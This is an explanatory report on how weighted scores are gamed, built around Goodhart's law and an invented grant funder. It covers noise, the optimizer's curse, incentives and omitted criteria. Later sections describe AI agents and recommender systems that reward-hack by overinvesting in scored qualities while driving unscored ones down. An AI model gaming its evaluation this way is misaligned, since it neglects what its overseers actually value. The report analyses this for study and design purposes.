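# How weighted scoring rules are gamed: Goodhart's law in weights, cutoffs and penalty factors

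## What a weighted score is and how Goodhart's law applies to it

A weighted score is a single number made by multiplying each criterion's measured value by a weight and adding the results. A criterion is a quality that counts towards a decision, such as expected benefit, and its weight is the number of points that one point on it adds to the total. Funders, regulators, buyers and AI developers use such scores to choose between options. *Comparative Evaluation of Performance Using Multiple Criteria* recommends a single measure for ranking people, products or projects on several criteria at once. It also warns that an evaluator who neglects the measure's purpose, or the relationship between the criteria, ends up with a needlessly complicated system or a misleading result.

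The evaluator sets the rule and acts on the scores. The proposer is the person, organisation or AI system whose proposal, bid or output is scored, and who gains from a high score. The score, S, only approximates the evaluator's goal, V. Gaming means raising S in ways that do not advance V, or that advance it less than the rise in S suggests.

Statisticians use "scoring rule" differently, for a formula that grades a probability forecast against what later happens. The rule is proper if forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. For example, suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is q and announces p, and the penalty is (1 − p)² if it rains and p² if it stays dry. The expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. A weighted score doesn't reward honesty in this way. The evaluator usually computes it before there is any outcome to check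 it against, and a proposer never loses points for claiming a larger benefit.

### A funder with three criteria

Take, as a running example, an invented funder that marks every proposal from 0 to 100 on benefit (B), feasibility (F) and evidence (E), and then computes

S = (0.5B + 0.3F + 0.2E) × P

P is a penalty factor, a multiplier that lowers the score of proposals in an unwanted class, here the riskier ones. It is 0.8 for medium risk and 0.5 for high risk. Low-risk proposals keep their full score (P = 1).

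The funder then applies two cutoffs, which are scores at which the decision changes. It approves proposals at 70 or above, sends those from 50 up to 70 to a review panel, and rejects the rest. The cutoffs divide the scores into three bands, called tiers. The funder treats all proposals in a tier alike, so a 51 and a 69 both go to the panel.

A proposal with B = 80, F = 60 and E = 70 gets 40 points for benefit, 18 for feasibility and 14 for evidence, for a total of 72 before the penalty. A medium-risk label reduces the score to 72 × 0.8 = 57.6, which sends the proposal to review. With a low-risk label, the score would have stayed at 72 and the proposal would have been approved.

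### Weights as exchange rates

The weights in a sum set the rate at which one criterion offsets another, which is more specific than the order of importance people tend to read into them. A point of benefit adds 0.5 to the sum and a point of evidence adds 0.2, so one point of benefit offsets 2.5 missing points of evidence or about 1.7 missing points of feasibility. The penalty factor doesn't change these rates, because it shrinks all three contributions in the same proportion.

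Because the score is a sum, a high value on one criterion makes up for a low value on another. This property is called compensation. Four low-risk proposals show how large this effect can be.

| B | F | E | S | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 | Review |
| 100 | 70 | 0 | 71 | Approve |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 70 | Approve |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 | Review |

A solid all-round proposal misses approval, while proposals with no evidence, or that the funder's assessors consider impossible to carry out, get it. A proposal with no benefit still reaches the panel if it is easy to carry out and well documented.

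Compensation isn't a flaw in itself, since many evaluators would accept somewhat weaker evidence in return for a larger benefit. But a plain sum applies the same rate of exchange across the whole scale, so the gain that offsets a drop from 70 to 60 also offsets a drop from 10 to 0. A funder that would never knowingly pay for an impossible project doesn't want that, so its formula matches its goal only over some middle range. Whether the mismatch matters depends on which proposals arrive.

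### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, whose original remark was about monetary policy. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank of England asked him in the late 1960s to find out whether incomes and interest rates could predict the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms would hold. His results, published in 1970, suggested that the relationship was quite stable. The Bank used them as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending, because if the relationship was stable, interest rates alone should be enough to control the money supply.

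The new system began in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the paper behind the law, describes running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Broad money, a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the equation implied. Goodhart attributes much of this to the change of regime. Once banks were free to compete, they offered much better interest on large deposits, so that some borrowers could arguably profit by redepositing the money they borrowed. Critics blamed lax policy instead. Goodhart was struck that, in most developed countries, the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for whichever definition of money the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. He made this observation in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia.

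*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the standard 1975 wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart's 1997 version drops the "tend to", which makes the claim stronger. In Goodhart's account, the banks were trying to attract deposits, and he does not suggest that anyone was trying to inflate the Bank of England's statistics. The original law concerns a correlation that a policymaker saw under one set of rules and relied on under another, so it can apply even when nobody cheats.

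Campbell's law consists of two claims that Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made about the evaluation of public programmes. The more officials use a number to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, some police forces under pressure over the share of crimes they solved failed to record complaints they had not cleared up. In another, private contractors in a Texarkana schools programme, who were paid according to pupils' gains on a test, taught the answers to items on it. In the funder's case, either problem can occur without the other. Applicants who exaggerate B make the score a worse measure, while those who drop a valuable project because it scores badly harm the supply of projects, even if every mark they receive is accurate.

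Manheim and Garrabrant note that Campbell arguably has precedence over Goodhart, but the concern predates both. V. F. Ridgway published a paper on the dysfunctional effects of performance measurement in 1956, two decades before the law had a name. According to a summary by James R. Martin, an accounting professor, the paper covered cases of harm from single measures, multiple measures and composite measures, which include weighted scores.

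The most quoted version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came last. Strathern (1997), an anthropologist, wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the spread of audit procedures through British universities, and credited the idea to the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student. She also described a nineteenth-century Cambridge examinations body that set up written tests "as a key means of raising standards" in schools, so in that case the measure was a target from the start.

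Strathern's sentence is too strong as a general claim. A funder that picks high-scoring proposals will often do better than one that picks at random, even though applicants know the formula. The sentence also leaves out any mechanism, which is partly why it is memorable, but we need to know what is breaking the link between S and V to say when the score fails and how badly.

### Four ways the link breaks

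Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In their basic model, a regulator cares about a goal but can see only a metric, and accepts every option whose metric reaches some threshold. The funder is in the same position, with V as the goal, S as the metric and 70 as the threshold. Their model uses a single metric, though they note that several metrics follow similar dynamics. A weighted score is already a single metric when the funder acts on it.

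*Regressional* Goodhart occurs whenever a metric measures its goal imprecisely. In the simplest model, the metric equals the goal plus random noise. If the funder's assessors sometimes mark too generously and sometimes too harshly, a proposal that scores 85 is more likely to have had generous assessors than harsh ones. The funder should therefore expect its true value to be lower than 85, by an amount that depends on how noisy the marks are. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental effect and say that no inexact metric can avoid it. It is also the mildest, because in their model options above the threshold still have higher value on average than options in general, even though they are worth less than their scores suggest.

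*Extremal* Goodhart appears when selection reaches cases unlike those on which the evaluator based the metric. Suppose a project brings its benefit only if it works, so that the funder's real goal behaves like B × F ÷ 100. Suppose also that four low-risk proposals, all with E = 70, each score S = 70. The first has B and F at 70 and 70, which gives a real value of 49. The second, at 64 and 80, has a real value of about 51, and the third, at 76 and 60, about 46. Across these three, the weighted sum approximates the product fairly well. The fourth, at 100 and 20, has a real value of 20 but the same score. If all its past applicants had resembled the first three, the funder could not have seen the problem in its records until a call for bolder ideas brought in proposals like the fourth.

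Manheim and Garrabrant call this version model insufficiency, because the formula was too simple from the start. They distinguish it from a change of regime, where the relationship changes beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the extremal form as especially worrying because it may not appear at all under weak selection.

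In *causal* Goodhart, the evaluator's own intervention causes the damage. Suppose the funder notices that applicants who submit a detailed timetable usually finish on time, and its assessors have learned to give those applicants high marks for feasibility. Wanting more projects to finish on time, the funder gives every applicant a timetable template. Feasibility marks rise by 20, every low-risk score rises by 6, and a proposal that would have scored 65 now passes with 71. Delivery doesn't improve, because good organisation had produced both the timetables and the punctuality. The funder has also lost information, since a timetable no longer distinguishes the organised applicants from the others. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of carrying an umbrella in the hope of making it rain.

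*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. An applicant whose honest marks come to 66 at low risk is four points short of approval. Eight more points of claimed benefit or twenty more points of apparent evidence would close the gap. If the applicant rewrites the benefit forecast to gain those eight points but doesn't change the project, S reaches 70 and V stays the same. This is gaming in the sense defined above. The other three mechanisms can lead a funder to poor choices even when every applicant is honest.

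Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial cases further. In some, the other party already has its own aims and takes advantage of the metric, which they consider the closest match to Campbell's law. In others, the evaluator creates the motive by attaching a reward to the metric. They call these cobra effects, after the supposed case of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A funder that awards grants by formula can expect both. It can also expect applicants to use the other three mechanisms, for instance by designing projects that do better on the weighted sum than on the real goal.

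Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four forms tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. This order suits their subject, a single agent searching ever harder through a large space of options, but it seems less reliable for grants and tenders. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the other party chooses what to select for after seeing the regulator's metric, and even weak selection by that party is enough to take over the regulator's choice. A funder that has only begun to rely on its scores may therefore meet the adversarial form in its first round, because the applicants do the optimising themselves.

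## Why the top-scoring proposal disappoints even when nobody games

Winning projects would turn out somewhat worse than their scores even if every applicant were honest, because picking the highest score favors proposals that were scored too high by chance. This is the regressional effect that Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable. A funder needs to know how large it is before blaming gaming for the rest of the shortfall.

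### The best of 100 honest proposals

Suppose each proposal's score S is its true value V plus a random error. V and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances of independent quantities add, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the highest of 100 scores averages about 2.51 × √2, or 3.55.

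V and the error enter the sum in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of any score. This also holds for the winner, because the funder chose it by looking only at scores. Its expected value is therefore about 1.77, and the other 1.77 of its score is luck.

Suppose that on the funder's scale the average proposal is worth 50 points, and V and the error each have a standard deviation of 10.

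| Number of proposals | Expected top score | Expected value of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 64.6 | 57.3 |
| 16 | 75.0 | 62.5 |
| 100 | 85.5 | 67.7 |

With 100 proposals, the winner typically scores more than 15 points above the approval cutoff of 70, but its expected value is below 70. A larger pool increases this overstatement but also improves the winner. The same applies when an applicant submits only the best-looking of many drafts.

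Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that the chosen option will disappoint on average even if the estimate for every option is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, yet the highest estimate averages 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because real differences then decide the winner more often. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation and found that the disappointment shrinks more slowly than they had first reported. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22, even though the evaluator picks the right option 73% of the time.

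"Curse" is a slightly misleading word. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the evaluator isn't necessarily choosing badly, only forecasting too optimistically. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the gap between the winner's estimated and true value from regret, which is the value lost by not choosing the option that was really best. In the example with 100 proposals, the funder overestimates its winner by about 18 points. The best project has an expected value of about 75, so the regret is only about 7 points, and the winner is still worth about 18 points more than a proposal picked at random.

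### Correcting the winner's score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the evaluator would have expected before seeing it. In the normal case the formula is

expected V = average + r × (S − average),

where r is the variance of V divided by the variance of V plus the variance of the error. With equal variances r is 0.5, so a score of 85.5 shrinks to about 67.7.

If r is the same for every proposal, shrinking doesn't change the ranking and matters only for decisions that depend on how high the expected values are, such as whether to approve anything at all. It can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. A proposal with a score of 85 and an r of 0.4 has an expected value of 64, while one with a score of 80 and an r of 0.8 has an expected value of 74, so the funder should prefer the second.

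The funder can estimate r by having two panels mark the same proposals separately. If their errors are independent, the correlation between the two sets of marks equals r. The funder can then compare the winners' actual worth with the shrunken forecast rather than with their raw scores. If winners with an average score of 85.5 turn out to be worth 60, selection on noise explains about 18 points of the shortfall and leaves about 8 unexplained. Gaming could explain those 8 points, but so could mistakes shared by both panels, which would make r look higher than it is.

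Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the overstatement in a setting without strategic applicants. They had language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school maths problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test items. In the main experiment, the examples of failures shown to the model came from a separate pool, so it could not tailor its instructions to the test items. With 16 test items, the final version's test score exceeded its accuracy on 600 unseen items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

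The simple theory explains only part of this. For versions accepted in the first round with 16 items, Hu and Tang's model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points and they observed 9.1, though the model was wrong by several points on individual tasks. In later rounds the program kept reusing the same items, whereas the theory assumes a fresh set each time. Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 items that had played no part in the selection removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. A funder could do the equivalent by having a new panel mark the winners again and using only the second mark as the forecast.

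No correction is best for every purpose. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, choosing the uncorrected top pick limited regret best, because it uses all the data to find the winner. Methods that pick the winner using one part of the data and estimate its value using another gave the best forecasts of that value when the options were similar, but the raw estimate was hard to beat when one option was far ahead. Corrections also tend to make an estimate more variable. An evaluator who wants strong evidence that a new option beats the existing one may reject a real improvement.

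### What extra criteria do to the error

Extra criteria reduce the error only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Suppose the funder replaces its single mark with four equally weighted marks, each a separate reading of V with an error variance of 1. If the errors are independent, averaging the marks cuts the error variance to 0.25. In the original units, the best of 100 proposals then has an expected score of 2.80 and an expected value of 2.24. With a single mark, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77, so averaging gives the funder a better project and a smaller gap between score and value.

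Now suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because one assessor fills in all four marks and is impressed by good writing. For k equally weighted criteria with error variance σ² and correlation ρ between the errors, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k).

With four criteria this comes to 0.625, and the winner's expected value is 1.97. Adding criteria shrinks the second term but leaves ρ unchanged, so even an unlimited number would raise the expected value only to 2.05. Unequal weights reduce the benefit of using several criteria. Under the funder's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, independent errors average out about as well as they would across 2.6 equally weighted criteria.

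If all the assessors are equally generous this year, the ranking stays the same but more proposals pass a fixed cutoff. Shrinking scores towards this year's average can't remove this shared error, because the average contains it too. Hu and Tang saw this problem with 16-item test sets. Shrinking removed most of the overstatement across all their runs, but the average error for individual tasks still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

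### Why the tails matter

So far, stronger selection has always led to better proposals. This depends on the normal distribution, which has light tails, so extreme values become rare very quickly. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about the average V of the options that score above a cutoff, as the cutoff rises without limit. Both assume that the error is independent of V. If the error is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, this average approaches the average of the whole pool, which is what choosing at random would give. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and V has no upper bound, the average V of the accepted options rises without limit.

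To reach a score of 20 in the original units, an average proposal needs an error of 20, while a very good one, with V = 2, needs only 18. If errors follow a normal distribution, an error above 18 is more than 10¹⁶ times as likely as one above 20, so very high scores come overwhelmingly from proposals with high V. If errors instead have a heavy tail, with the chance of an error above x falling in proportion to 1 ÷ x³, an error above 18 is only about 1.4 times as likely as one above 20. Only about 2% of proposals have a V of 2 or more, so most of those that reach 20 are then ordinary proposals with an enormous error. As the cutoff rises, the factor of 1.4 shrinks towards 1.

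Marks from 0 to 100 can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because the scale stops at 100. The danger is greater for a funder that ranks proposals by estimated benefit per pound, where one misplaced decimal point can multiply the result by ten. There is little evidence on how common heavy-tailed errors are. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, programs that score a language model's answers in place of a human judge. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too but doesn't prove it.

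Independence is the less plausible assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice. They describe a case where the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V, yet raising the cutoff eventually stops increasing the average V of accepted proposals. Proposals with V between −1 and 1 get noisy scores, and the funder scores all others exactly, so very high scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle group. Kwa and colleagues say the average V of those accepted tends to 0. The distributions they specify give 1, because the better members of the middle group reach a very high score more easily, but the average stops rising in either case. A funder could face something similar if it knows its excellent applicants well and has to guess about the mediocre ones.

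Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analysed the case where V and the error are related. If both are normal and V varies more than the error, V still rises with the cutoff whatever their correlation. But the score becomes less useful for distinguishing between the proposals that pass. In the example with equal variances and independent errors, the correlation between S and V is 0.71 across all proposals, 0.38 in the top tenth and 0.30 in the top hundredth. This decline is part of the case for choosing by lottery among the top scorers.

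They also constructed a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to occur where V is low. Raising the cutoff then drives V to its minimum, which is worse than choosing at random. A lighter tail makes V fall faster in this example, so lighter tails aren't always safer when V and the error are related. These examples are mathematical constructions and don't show how often real metrics behave this way.

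### When true value rises and then falls

A score can also mislead without any random error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which the outcomes contain no noise and the evaluator's model fits past data accurately. But the model is slightly too simple, and its predictions are worst for the option it ranks highest. The predicted outcome for that option is more than half of the best achievable, while the true outcome is zero. This is the extremal problem again, and a second panel applying the same formula wouldn't reveal it.

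Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how often optimising a proxy first improves the true goal and then makes it worse. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions to take by trying to collect as much reward as possible. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids to cross, and gave each one a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it to varying degrees. Then they optimised each proxy with increasing strength and tracked the true reward, which peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on the environments and rewards they sampled, so it is weak evidence of how often the same thing happens in grant-making.

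Their explanation is geometric, and it applies to weighted scores because both rewards in their setting are weighted sums. They represent each way of behaving as a point whose coordinates are how often the program takes each action in each situation. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces. In a small example, two quantities, x and y, can't be negative and can't total more than 10. The goal is V = x + 2y, but the score is S = 2x + y.

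A proposal that starts at zero and raises the score S as fast as possible adds two units of x for each unit of y. The goal V rises too, because the directions of S and V are only about 37 degrees apart. At x = 6.67 and y = 3.33, the proposal reaches the limit of 10 on x + y, with S at 16.7 and V at 13.3. After that, S can rise only by trading y for x along the limit. By x = 10 and y = 0, S has reached 20 and V has dropped to 10. The score was imperfect from the start, but pursuing it did no damage until S and V could no longer rise together. Such a fall in V is less likely when the angle between score and goal is smaller.

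Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. The evaluator sets an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true goal, then stops optimising once the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved drops below sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's weight vector. In the example, the weights 2 and 1 give a vector of length √5, or 2.24. If the evaluator knows the angle exactly, sin(θ) is 0.6 and the threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance on the first stretch but only 0.71 on the slide, so the rule stops at the corner between them, where V is at its peak.

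The rule prevented the fall in every tested case, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It is deliberately pessimistic and stops as soon as performance on any goal within the angle θ could start to fall, even if performance on the actual goal would have kept improving. It also needs a reliable θ. The evaluator can estimate θ by judging some cases directly against the real goal, for instance with experts, but if the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

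## How weights direct a proposer's effort

So far this report has treated each proposal's qualities as fixed, but applicants who know the weights can use them to decide what to work on. This can distort a project even if every mark is accurate, because the applicant does real work on the wrong things.

Suppose that e units of effort on a criterion raise it by e points and cost the applicant c × e² ÷ 2. Each further unit costs more than the last, and a high c means that the criterion is hard to improve. With a weight of w, the effort adds w × e to the score. If a point of score is worth one unit of cost to the applicant, it chooses e to maximise

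w × e − c × e² ÷ 2.

One more unit of effort adds w to the score and costs c × e, so the applicant stops when these are equal, at e = w ÷ c. With the funder's weights and some invented costs, the efforts are:

| Criterion | Weight w | Cost c | Effort w ÷ c | Added to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Feasibility | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Evidence | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

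The proposer puts the most effort into evidence, although it has the lowest weight, and only an eighth into benefit, which has half the total weight. The funder would have to give benefit ten times the weight of evidence for the proposer to put equal effort into both.

This can be what the funder wants. Let v be the amount that one point on a criterion adds to the funder's goal. If the funder also cares about the applicant's costs, the ideal effort is v ÷ c, and weights equal to v produce it. Evidence gets more work because it is easier to improve. Problems arise when the weights differ from v, or when a funder chooses them to express its priorities and expects effort to follow in the same proportions.

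If each further unit of improvement on a feature takes the same effort as the last, an applicant puts all its effort into the feature that adds the most to its score per unit of effort, which in the table is evidence. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) makes this assumption and gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants. The bank can safely use the true formula for creditworthiness if that feature is one that makes people more creditworthy, such as taking a money-management course, but has a problem if it is something like moving spending between credit cards.

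Work on one criterion can also improve another. If each unit of work on benefit also produced a unit of evidence, perhaps because the applicant runs a larger trial, that work would have an effective weight of 0.7, and the effort on benefit would rise from 0.1 to 0.14. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) includes such spillovers in its model. People in that model also have to estimate the weights from the scores of others in their group, so they direct their effort by their estimates, which may be wrong.

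### The angle between score and goal

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that paying people on a measure other than the employer's real objective generally fails to produce ideal effort, even if they don't mind risk. The size of the loss depends on how the measure relates to the objective. Feltham and Xie (1994) used the term "congruity" for a good match between them. When both are weighted sums, congruity depends on the angle between their weight vectors.

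The directions of the earlier goal V = x + 2y and score S = 2x + y are about 37 degrees apart. If c is 1 for both x and y, ideal effort is 1 on x and 2 on y, which gives a V of 5 at a cost of 2.5, or a net value of 2.5. An applicant who pursues the score puts 2 into x and 1 into y. The cost is the same but V is only 4, so the net value is 1.5.

The evaluator can do slightly better by weakening the reward. If each point of score is worth only 0.8 to the applicant, the efforts fall to 1.6 and 0.8 and the net value rises to 1.6, the highest possible without changing the weights. In general, the best reward strength achieves a fraction cos²(θ) of the ideal net value, where θ is the angle between score and goal. Here that fraction is 64%. At 90 degrees it is zero, and the evaluator should attach no reward to the score.

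When costs differ, the evaluator has to divide each weight by the square root of its cost before measuring the angle. Suppose the funder's true values are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 rather than 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The two sets are 18 degrees apart, but adjusting for the costs in the table widens the angle to 24 degrees, and the best attainable share is 83%. A score may therefore work well for applicants with one set of costs and badly for others.

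### When weak incentives are better

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why many jobs pay a fixed wage even where employers could measure and reward output. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer pays a fixed amount plus a rate for each unit of measured performance, and the measurements contain random error. Like the applicant above, the worker puts effort into each task until its marginal cost equals the rate.

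If the tasks don't compete for effort and the errors are independent, the best rate for a task is

w = v ÷ (1 + r × c × σ²),

where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. With perfect measurement, w equals v. Noise lowers the best rate because the worker wants compensation for an uncertain income. A high c lowers it too, since the worker hardly responds to a reward for something so difficult.

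The more important result concerns tasks that do compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom take the example of teachers who teach both basic skills, which a test can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. Assume that the test has no random error and that teachers would do some of both without a bonus. The best rate for test results is then

w = v₁ − k × v₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are the values of the two kinds of teaching and k is the amount of higher-order teaching that one more unit of basic teaching displaces. If both values are 1 and k is 0.5, the best rate is 0.5. If higher-order teaching is worth 2, the best rate is zero, although basic skills are valuable and the test measures them perfectly. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, k is negative and the rate should be higher than v₁.

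In their example of a home-remodelling contractor, the homeowner can measure whether the job is finished on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and a job without any attention to detail is worthless. The contractor cares only about the total hours worked, not how they are divided, and is content to work some hours without a bonus. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then shifts all the contractor's effort to speed. A fixed fee is better because the contractor is then willing to split the time as the homeowner asks.

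That all-or-nothing result holds only if the two kinds of attention are perfect substitutes to the contractor and the contractor does good work without a specific reward for it. If people do nothing unless paid, weak incentives produce weak effort on everything.

Some evidence fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms which found that difficulty in measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff instead of using independent representatives. They also note that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. But these patterns in how firms organise themselves don't show that stronger incentives would have done harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves mention that another reason home-remodelling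 contracts rarely reward punctuality is that the plans change so often.

A funder's closest equivalent to a fixed wage is to give every eligible applicant the same grant or the same chance of one. A milder version is to leave out of the score a measurable criterion that draws effort away from something important that assessors can't mark. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another. A funder could similarly run one scheme with strong rewards for projects with measurable results, and another with weak rewards for exploratory work.

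### Criteria that the score omits

If each criterion draws on separate resources, leaving one out of the score gives applicants no reason to work on it, but doesn't reduce the work they were already doing. Omission does more damage when scored and omitted criteria draw on the same resources.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a case in which a person cares about several attributes of the world but scores a robot on only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. If the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise a scored attribute.

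One of their examples is a system that recommends online content. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The designers score only revenue and engagement, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

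Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total value of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, the total climbs to 20, with all four attributes at 5. It then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 and the others at zero. The designers would have seen only good results until the total peaked.

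Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when the loss has no limit. Any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The second condition often fails in grant-making. If an applicant doesn't share its data, the worst outcome is that nobody gets the data, so the loss is limited. An omitted safety criterion is more worrying because an accident can do harm that far outweighs the project's value.

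They show that an evaluator can avoid the decline by changing the score as conditions change, so that at each stage it rewards the attributes that add the most value per unit of resource. In the example, these are revenue and engagement at the start, when both are scarce. Once all four attributes reach 5, none deserves priority and the designers should stop. This method requires the designers to judge the attributes they left out of the score, and to revise it faster than the system can do damage. It also assumes that the system doesn't waste resources, because a wasteful system could destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere.

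### Is the distortion inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a stronger claim about AI systems. They argue that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into the qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover, whichever training method its developers use. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort between several qualities. Each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns. The evaluation covers some of the qualities, and the agent acts as if it gave each quality an effective weight of

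- λ × w + (1 − λ) × v if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ) × v if it doesn't.

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the agent follows the score instead of the goal. Wang and Huang define a distortion index, D, as the effective weight divided by v. An evaluator who can estimate v and λ and work out w from the evaluation system can calculate D before using the agent.

Suppose the funder's goal has values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the score omits evidence and gives benefit a weight of 0.52 and feasibility a weight of 0.48. Let λ be 0.5, and let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. The proposer then divides effort in proportion to the squares of the effective weights.

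| Criterion | Effective weight | D | Ideal share of effort | Actual share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0.51 | 1.02 | 65.8% | 61.6% |
| Feasibility | 0.39 | 1.30 | 23.7% | 36.0% |
| Evidence | 0.10 | 0.50 | 10.5% | 2.4% |

Omitted qualities must get less than their ideal effort. At the agent's best split, a little more effort earns the same reward on every quality, measured in effective weights. Omitted qualities have the lowest D, so if one got its ideal effort, every scored quality would get more than its own ideal effort, and the total would exceed the budget.

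Wang and Huang make two further claims about the index D that don't follow from their model. They say that a higher D means more effort, but in the table feasibility has a higher D than benefit and gets less effort. They also say that the agent overinvests in a scored quality whenever its D is above 1, but benefit has a D of 1.02 and gets less than its ideal share. Their proof treats v as the same for every quality. In this example, D correctly ranks the qualities by the ratio of actual to ideal effort, but overinvestment starts at a D of about 1.05.

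The distortion that Wang and Huang call "inevitable" comes from their assumption that some qualities have no weight in the score. They attribute it to an evaluation with fewer dimensions than the goal, but a weighted score always has one dimension. Maximising that score is the same as maximising the goal if it covers everything the funder cares about and its weights equal v. Their assumption is narrower than the claim that no finite evaluation can be complete.

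Two other assumptions reduce the effort spent on omitted qualities. Total effort is fixed, so any effort the score draws to one quality must come from elsewhere. And under the formula for effective weights, the more an agent follows the score, the less it cares about the goal. The omitted qualities would keep their ideal effort if the score instead added to the agent's existing motivation and working on one quality didn't make it harder to work on the others, but dropping only one of the two assumptions isn't enough.

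The theorem also does not imply that the distortion is large. In the example, total value is only 2% below the ideal. Even with λ close to 1, so that the agent cares almost entirely about the score, the loss is about 7%. The agent then puts almost no effort into evidence, but evidence was worth little, and the effort goes to other useful things. The loss would be much greater if the omitted quality were the most valuable one.

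Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI agents get more tools, since each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to evaluate and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluator who can run three checks per tool would cover at most 55% of them in the first case and 6% in the second. This is a good reason to expect gaps in evaluation, but it doesn't establish their claim that the harm grows without limit, because trivial and vital interactions are counted equally.

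### Which kinds of effort a weighted sum can induce

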